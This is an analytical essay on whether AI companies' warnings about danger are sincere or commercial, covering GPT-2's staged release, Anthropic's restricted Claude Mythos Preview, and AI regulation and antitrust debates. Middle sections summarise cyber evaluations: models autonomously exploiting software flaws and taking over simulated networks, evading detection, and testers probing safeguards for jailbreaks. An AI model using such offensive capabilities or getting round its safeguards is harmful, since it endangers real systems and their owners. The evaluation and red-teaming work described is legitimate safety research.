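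Howard then estimated that another organization could probably copy GPT-2 within a few months for about $100,000. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, and he doubled that to allow for trial and error. He liked the few months' delay because it resembled the computer security custom of giving people time to prepare before publishing a flaw. However, he thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government, which could easily afford $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

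His estimate was about right. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had copied GPT-2 and would publish the result in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that they could. By the time OpenAI released the full version in November, other developers had released larger models.

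### What OpenAI found, and what it could not see

OpenAI's partners showed that GPT-2 could do some of what the company had feared. In a Cornell University study, 72 percent of one group of readers found its articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Larger versions of the model wrote more credible text, but the gains shrank. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI said that the small gain between the last two made it more willing to publish the full version.

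It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had been monitoring online forums where people organize disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone had written code to do so, and the people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues believed press coverage of OpenAI's announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought.

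The lack of misuse doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to be cautious, though people who call GPT-2 a false alarm can cite that admission. The full model was unavailable for the whole period the finding covers, so the lack of misuse could mean either that the model was fairly harmless or that withholding it worked. OpenAI was watching public forums, and it acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

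OpenAI's decision has to be judged by what it knew at the time, so even a perfect record of what happened afterwards would not be enough. Suppose OpenAI had good reason in February to see a 10 percent chance that an immediate release would lead to a large disinformation campaign. Nine times out of ten there would have been no such campaign, and a delay of nine months could still have been sensible. OpenAI had an unusually fluent model and no experience of how the public would use one. That seems enough to justify a short delay that other laboratories could end by doing their own work, though it would not have justified a permanent ban. Others continued to release models in stages, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that some researchers still recommended doing so.

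### Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's report on GPT-2. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic made a much more specific claim about danger. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company said AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws.

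Anthropic gave three examples. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model had combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Developers had already fixed all of these. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic limited the information hazard by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of the details. Nobody can read the flaw from the fingerprint, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that it had them in April.

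Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. These organizations were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Once the free credit ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

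Headlines called Mythos Preview "too dangerous to release". Anthropic itself said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but eventually wanted customers to use models of this class "at scale", once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, called this "fear-based marketing". According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and said that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had spread the warning in a video about Mythos that critics considered alarmist, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he said he was "50/50" on whether those critics were right.

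VentureBeat reported that Anthropic made the announcement at the same time as it announced a very large deal for computing power with Google and Broadcom, both of which were launch partners in Glasswing.

### The June release

On 9 June Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the public under the name Claude Fable 5. Several people, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, complained that something too dangerous for the public in April had become a product by June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also noted that Anthropic had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months.

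The model was no weaker than in April. Anthropic said that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it launched the same day for its Glasswing partners, were the same underlying model, and that Mythos 5 was comparable to the April model or somewhat stronger. Fable 5 differed in its safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check its users' requests. If a request appears to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt at distillation, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It also began keeping records of all use of these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Mythos 5 users did not face the cybersecurity restrictions.

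Whether Marcus's complaint is justified therefore depends on how well the safeguards work. Outsiders invited by Anthropic spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. Another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques and could not get Fable 5 to comply with any harmful request about cyberattacks, though each attempt was a single message. But the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent all such jailbreaks and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or testers it engaged and deserves less weight than the institute's result.

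Dianne Na Penn, who manages products at Anthropic, told Fortune that the company released the model when it did because it had become more confident in the safeguards. That is consistent with what Anthropic had said in April. The safeguards also made the product worse. Anthropic admitted that they blocked some harmless requests, and for the time being they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic would have had little reason to accept these limits if it had only wanted to look dangerous.

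There was commercial pressure as well. Anthropic wrote that it had accepted overly broad safeguards in order to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could. The price was $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half that of Mythos Preview but twice that of Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!* in The Batch. Anthropic also planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when it had enough computing capacity. A shortage of capacity may have made it easier to limit access in April too, although the April announcement gave only safety reasons. (A US government order interrupted access to both models later in June.)

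### What outsiders found

Two days after the June release, the research group Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker needs both skills, which both sides had tended to treat as one.

The evidence on exploits favoured Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said that the two models were equally good and that GPT-5.5 had gone on sale without any catastrophe. Epoch AI attributed part of this disagreement to differences between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used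 an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. Several older tests were also so easy for both models that they could not show a difference.

The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. These increases may support Anthropic's claim, but they may also reflect a bigger search, because the company had just handed out up to $100 million of free use for finding flaws. A much bigger search will find more flaws even if the tool is no better than last year's. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and that total has the same problem.

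Partners praised the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as highly as elite human researchers, though the model had found no new kinds of flaw. This praise is useful, but the partners had received the model free and early. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was any better than the earlier tools. This supports LeCun's view that other models could already do much of the work, although curl had been checked so thoroughly that there may have been little left to find.

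### Could small open models do the same?

AISLE, a start-up that also uses AI to find software flaws, tested LeCun's argument more directly. It reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. If so, Anthropic was wrong to present its model as the source of the danger, and restricting access to it would achieve little, because anyone could run the small models at home.

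But recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it. By the time AISLE ran its test, Anthropic had said which programs contained the flaws and what kind they were. Someone searching for an unknown flaw has to go through millions of lines of code, most of it sound. A model that recognizes real flaws may also report many that don't exist. To reproduce Anthropic's result, a small model would have to search whole programs without hints and write working exploits, the skill in which Mythos Preview had the clearest lead. We would also need to know how many false alarms the small model raised for each real flaw.

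AISLE's result still matters, because many people searching in parallel with a cheap model could find many flaws even if the model is right only occasionally. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer one's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. These advantages help because the people who check each report are often volunteers with little time, but they are less dramatic than what most people took from the April announcement.

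### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It relies on companies for early access but has no product of its own to promote. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model completed 73 percent of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also used a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that the model tries to take over. Its range called The Last Ones requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The institute cautioned that the network was small and weakly defended, the model started with access to it, nobody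 tried to stop the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which did better, along with GPT-5.5. It then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. The designers did not leave a way in for the model to find, although they had done so in the earlier ranges.

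| Published | Simulated network | Model | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
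| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figures for May in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* show that OpenAI had matched the first Mythos result within weeks. Anthropic had correctly predicted in April that such abilities would soon spread to other developers. This spread also made the restriction on Anthropic's own model less useful, since GPT-5.5 was already on sale with OpenAI's safeguards.

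GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and less expensive to run in the December results. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". According to the institute, the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, its highest danger level. Broadly, OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can attack many well-protected real systems without human help.

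These tests had limits too. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models ran with their safeguards off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do. OpenAI said that in its own tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests to Astra still got through, before any account monitoring. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup mistake gave the model a head start and that, again, no security team was watching.

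The missing security team may matter a good deal. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested how well models avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent, even though it beat Zero Energy every time and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Irregular concluded that attackers using GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

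### Can a true warning also be marketing?

If the warnings were marketing, testers should have found less danger than the companies announced. That happened to some extent with GPT-2, when OpenAI itself lowered its estimate of the threat. It did not happen with the Astra models or with Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, which Epoch AI and the British institute both confirmed. The exaggerated part of the Mythos story was the impression that only this model could find the flaws. Anthropic encouraged that impression by presenting the model's best discoveries without showing how many an earlier model could have made with the same budget. Headlines then left out the condition about safeguards, which made the June release look like more of a reversal than it was.

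Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive. Its announcement contained a genuine warning, test results in which its model beat all others at programming, and a price list. The company also offered a free trial to some of the world's biggest software buyers. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that everyone should read the documents companies publish with a new model as advertising for customers and investors, even though much in them may be true. That seems right, and it applies equally to Altman's company, OpenAI. Four months after he accused Anthropic of selling fear, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its own next model, and the December tests suggest that it was telling the truth.

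## What rules have the warning companies asked for?

If the capture charge is right, the companies that warn about AI will have asked for rules that only the owner of a closed model can follow. Much of what they asked for is public, so we can check.

The table lists a suggestion by OpenAI's Sam Altman, three laws or bills that the companies lobbied over, and the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Lawmakers usually identify the most powerful models by the amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times as high as one of 10²⁵.

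| Proposal | Who it would bind | What it means for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's licence, May 2023 | Developers above some level of capability | No burden below that level; unclear above it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Makers of general-purpose models, with the heaviest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Less paperwork, but only below the threshold |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developer also answers for many modified copies |
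| SB 53, California, 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same duties as for closed models |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developers above 10²⁵ operations with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Same duties as for closed models |

### Altman's licence

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. Altman suggested setting the threshold at models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He also said the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source projects.

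A licensing requirement would control who can enter the industry. Altman spoke well of open source, but his proposal would let developers publish open models without a licence only while the models were weak. Once an open model could help someone make a biological agent, its publisher would need a licence. An agency might well refuse one to a company that could not monitor users or withdraw the model, and Altman did not say whether it should.

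OpenAI had dropped the idea of licensing by May 2025, when Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek had by then given away a model that competed with OpenAI's best, so a licensing requirement would have benefited OpenAI more than in 2023. That spring OpenAI did suggest that the United States and its allies bar Chinese models that threatened privacy and security, and it described DeepSeek as controlled by the Chinese state. Such a ban would have hurt an open rival directly, although OpenAI's stated reason was China and not biological weapons.

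By the summer of 2026 Altman had changed his position again. According to *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, he told reporters at the Capitol that he was open to mandatory testing before release, but that the "right version matters a lot".

### The European AI Act

OpenAI was lobbying in Europe before Altman spoke to the Senate. In September 2022 it sent European Union officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, a category that would have required testing, documentation and human oversight. Billy Perrigo of Time magazine, who published the paper in June 2023, noted that the European Parliament's later draft left general-purpose models out of the high-risk category and gave them lighter duties. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned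 AI law, but he withdrew the remark within days.

Wanting a licence requirement for future models that help make weapons is consistent with wanting light rules for GPT-3, which was mostly a writing tool. But OpenAI asked for strict rules in a country where none were close to passing, and for lenient rules where a law was coming.

Developers of open models also lobbied to narrow the law. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded Mistral, a start-up that publishes the weights of many of its models, and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company. An expert interviewed for the paper also described attempts to widen the law's exemption for open source and to raise its computing threshold, so that the law would cover fewer models.

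The final law allows fines on makers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, while Meta refused. This fits the idea that closed developers find such rules easier to accept, but OpenAI had worked to make them less strict.

### California's two bills

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, went much further. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, pay for a yearly independent audit and be able to shut its model down. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million of damage. For a first violation, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation.

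Publishers of open weights had two main complaints. A developer would have stayed responsible for modified copies of its model unless whoever modified them spent at least $10 million doing so. The duty to shut down a model also seemed at first to cover copies on machines the developer did not control. The legislature later limited that duty to copies the developer controlled, but kept the responsibility for modified copies.

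Meta opposed the bill, saying it would discourage companies from publishing weights. Andreessen Horowitz ran a campaign against it on behalf of start-ups. OpenAI also opposed it, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Anthropic first asked for changes, including one to prevent the state from suing before any harm had occurred. After the legislature accepted many of them, Dario Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

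Amodei later explained his doubts in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary safety rules that requirements which turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of the effort, while the rules leave out some of the biggest risks. When this happens, a company can change its own rules much more easily than a legislature can change a law. Amodei also wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's size threshold because it was too low.

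SB 1047 is probably the best test of the regulatory capture charge before 2026. Its rule on modified copies would have burdened open models far more than closed ones, so a closed developer that mainly wanted to get rid of open rivals should have supported it. OpenAI fought the bill, and Anthropic asked for a weaker version and then gave it lukewarm support. The simplest explanation is that the bill would also have exposed them to lawsuits, and they cared more about this than about hurting open rivals such as Meta. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

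SB 53, the disclosure law that Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not require developers to be able to shut down their models or make them liable for what others do to those models.

OpenAI, which did not join Anthropic in supporting the bill, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed the European code or a federal testing agreement. Meta called the law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz said the law had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups but complained that it regulated how companies develop AI, which the firm said could entrench the biggest ones. The exemption for smaller companies that Amodei stresses is not quite complete. A developer with less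 than $500 million in revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a short report on it and tell the state about serious incidents.

The large laboratories were already publishing safety frameworks, so the law required little new of them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the state to write their existing practices into law, because they then avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals failed and that more modest ones mirroring industry practice became law. The companies therefore had considerable influence over what passed, but they used it to keep the rules light.

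### How a neutral rule can favour large companies

A rule that applies to everybody can favour the biggest companies, as with the American drug rules that Peltzman discussed, because much of the cost of complying does not depend on a company's size. Testing a model for its ability to help make a biological weapon costs about the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Economists call seeking such rules "raising rivals' costs". The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, adds to Yandle's story that the Baptists keep lawmakers' attention on harms, which gives lobbyists a chance to shape the resulting rules in their favour.

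Suppose that testing, audits and lawyers cost every developer $20 million a year. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue for three imaginary companies.

| Company (invented figures) | Annual revenue | Cost without a size threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $40 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Medium | $800 million | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Start-up | $100 million | 20% | none |

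A threshold spares the start-up costs that might otherwise put it out of business, but leaves the medium-sized company paying fifty times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. A threshold can also discourage a company from growing past it. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching the $500 million threshold, but WIRED replied that a handful of promising ones arguably could.

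Even for the medium-sized company, the rule may not be much of a barrier. If training a frontier model costs $1 billion, another $20 million adds 2 percent. An economist told Wei and colleagues that the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs.

Liability can cost developers of open models more than developers of closed ones, and a size threshold does not fix this. Suppose two medium-sized companies differ only in that one publishes its weights, and each would have to pay $400 million if somebody used its model to cause a disaster. If the chance of this is 0.5 percent a year for the closed company, which keeps control of its safeguards, and 2.5 percent for the open one, their expected costs are $2 million and $10 million a year, respectively.

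Whether such a rule unfairly penalizes openness depends on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what already exists, and the text of the bill can't settle that. If open weights make a disaster five times as likely, the rule only makes each company pay for the danger it creates, as it would a chemical plant. If the chances are equal because a criminal could get the same help from a search engine, a court that blames the open company for every misuse will charge it for harm that would have happened anyway.

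Shutdown duties are even harder to apply to open models. In the summer of 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large companies to be able to stop a model or cut off customers' access to it in an emergency, with fines of roughly $20 million a day. Nobody can do that once the weights have been downloaded, so applying the duty to open models would amount to a ban. The bill avoids this by covering only models that a company hosts. Mowshowitz supports the bill but considers the exemption special treatment, because it excuses open models from the duty for the same reason they are unsafe, which is that they can't be shut down. He also expects defenders of open models to worry that a later government will change the definition of which models are covered.

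### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought disclosure was enough. Amodei wrote that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview had made the risks clear, and compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. Anthropic's framework would require large developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would check the results, and an agency could fine a developer or stop it from releasing further models.

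The framework has no separate rule for open weights and says that the agency should hold all covered models of equal ability to the same standards. Three of its provisions would nevertheless be hard on a powerful open model:

- The evaluator would judge whether a model is dangerous "even taking active safeguards into account". Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so it would be more likely to fail.
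- In extreme cases the agency could order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which the publisher of downloaded weights cannot do.
- Developers would have to protect their weights from theft, a duty that makes little sense for a company that gives them away.

The charge of regulatory capture is stronger here than it was for either California law. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes the power to block models as the first part of a plan to restrict open source. It also cites Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony, in which he warned that releasing ever larger open models was leading toward danger.

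There is also evidence on the other side. The size thresholds would exempt most developers of open models. The agency could act only on a list of specified violations, and a company could challenge it in court, so it would be hard to use its power to favour Anthropic. Anthropic's models would have to pass the same tests, and would usually face them first because the company is one of the leaders. Amodei says the company has argued for testing frontier models more strictly than less advanced ones, which helps challengers. But he also supports testing open models as they get closer to the frontier, where they compete with Anthropic's.

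Other closed developers did not support a crackdown on open models either. OpenAI and Google both signed a letter defending open weights that summer. OpenAI had published its own plan for regulation eight days before Anthropic's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan described pre-emption, under which a federal law would override state laws, much more fully than the tests and thresholds on which the rest of the plan depended. Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state laws in place unless it passed something at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. A company trying to avoid regulation would prefer OpenAI's order of priorities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested something like FINRA, the private body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and Amodei also supported that. Such a regulator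 would have ready access to experts, but the industry could influence it more easily than it could a government agency.

The Trump administration, which had made the capture accusation, later began to consider similar rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how, after Mythos Preview appeared, officials discussed a formal government review of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to theirs. Its author, Casey Newton, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The officials had no wish to please Anthropic, since the administration was trying to get government agencies to stop using its products. Their change of mind suggests that there are reasons for testing besides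 any benefit to the company.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, compares AI with restaurants. Chains probably cope better with food safety rules than family businesses do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and he thinks the public is better off with the rules. This is a good answer to people who treat all regulation as industry capture. However, a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier laboratory, and the restaurant business has no equivalent of open models, which are given away free and which AI rules might forbid.

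### In which direction do companies usually push?

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture more broadly than most of the critics do, and include industry influence that produces a rule too weak to protect the public. They add that some of the accusations look self-serving, and cite statements by Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun as examples.

The researchers interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and they promised anonymity so that people could speak freely. They gave each expert a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

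| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as deciding which risks lawmakers discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and working with academics | 10 |
| Controlling information about models | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting comes closest to what critics say about warnings of catastrophe. But most of the experts' examples were arguments against regulation: that America must beat China, that safety rules would harm innovation, or that open source drives economic growth. Some showed companies promoting their own voluntary safety policies as a model for the law. One expert did complain that attention to text and image generation left military and police uses of AI out of the discussion.

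Most of the experts feared companies would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. Most did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues also cite reports that companies which support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private, as OpenAI's lobbying in Europe suggests.

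The study was small, and its sample was not random. It recorded what experts believed and did not count what lobbyists asked for. Part of it is also out of date. One expert said that companies were not yet trying to build barriers through regulation because they had not succeeded in selling their products, but by mid-2026 Anthropic had annual revenue of tens of billions of dollars to protect. Still, the general finding agrees with what happened to the European law and SB 1047, where most of the large companies worked for less regulation.

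### The calls to slow down, September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. None of the earlier proposals had asked for this. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, quotes Amodei's conclusion that "we owe it to humanity to try".

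Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. OpenAI called for US-led safety standards. According to ABC News, its representatives told reporters that independent auditors should check the laboratories' progress if the government would not regulate.

Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei wrote that the companies would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

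Companies that tell each other about a new way around their safeguards are not limiting competition. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But an agreement about how fast to improve their products would be much closer to a cartel. Each company could spend less on research without fear that the others would overtake it, and customers would wait longer for better models.

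Critics focused on the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse, though they wanted safety talks to go ahead under a different structure. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and protection from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic needed AI to remain an oligopoly unless the company's revenue kept growing at the same extraordinary rate.

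Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offered a more sympathetic criticism. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares.

Amodei had already answered part of this in August, when he discussed an earlier letter about pacing. He wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would slow only the very best models and would not constrain developers who were catching up. He said this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs" and helps challengers, including those with open weights. If the best open models are several months behind and the leading models stop improving for that long, the open models catch up and customers have less reason to pay for the leading ones.

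That is a strong reply, but it doesn't cover what happens when the challengers reach the frontier. If the same limit then applies to them, they can catch up with Anthropic but never pass it. A slowdown would be hard to call a cartel if it lasted a fixed time or ended once safety tests had improved, but it would be reasonable to suspect one if the slowdown were open-ended and today's leaders controlled it.

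Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. A day later Chris Lehane, its policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and asked for triple damages and a court order to stop.

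Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own statements, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs allege that the executives proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They argue that Amodei's remark about a waiver shows the companies knew they might be breaking the law, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they went ahead anyway. A defender could answer that companies can each call a slowdown wise without agreeing to one, and can discuss safety without promising anything about pace.

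The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' fears are fake. They do not need to, because an agreement between competitors can be illegal even if everyone who joins it is sincere. The openness of the episode is some evidence against a secret scheme. However, an industry that wanted a cartel would do best to ask the government for permission, and critics say these companies did so.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for a law and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily in the meantime. If Congress set the pace, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because the companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with one another. Congress would also have to decide whether a challenger could ever overtake the leaders.

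## Did AI companies try to restrict open-weight models in 2026?

No major AI company publicly asked for a ban on open-weight models in 2026. But in July, US officials considered measures that would have stopped American businesses from using Chinese ones. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately pushed for restrictions. Anthropic says it has never supported a ban, and OpenAI signed a letter opposing one.

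### Kimi K3

In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that the model beat leading American models on several benchmarks and was the first Chinese model to top Frontend Code Arena, a platform for comparing AI systems. Kimi K3 was also much cheaper, and American companies were increasingly choosing Chinese models to save money.

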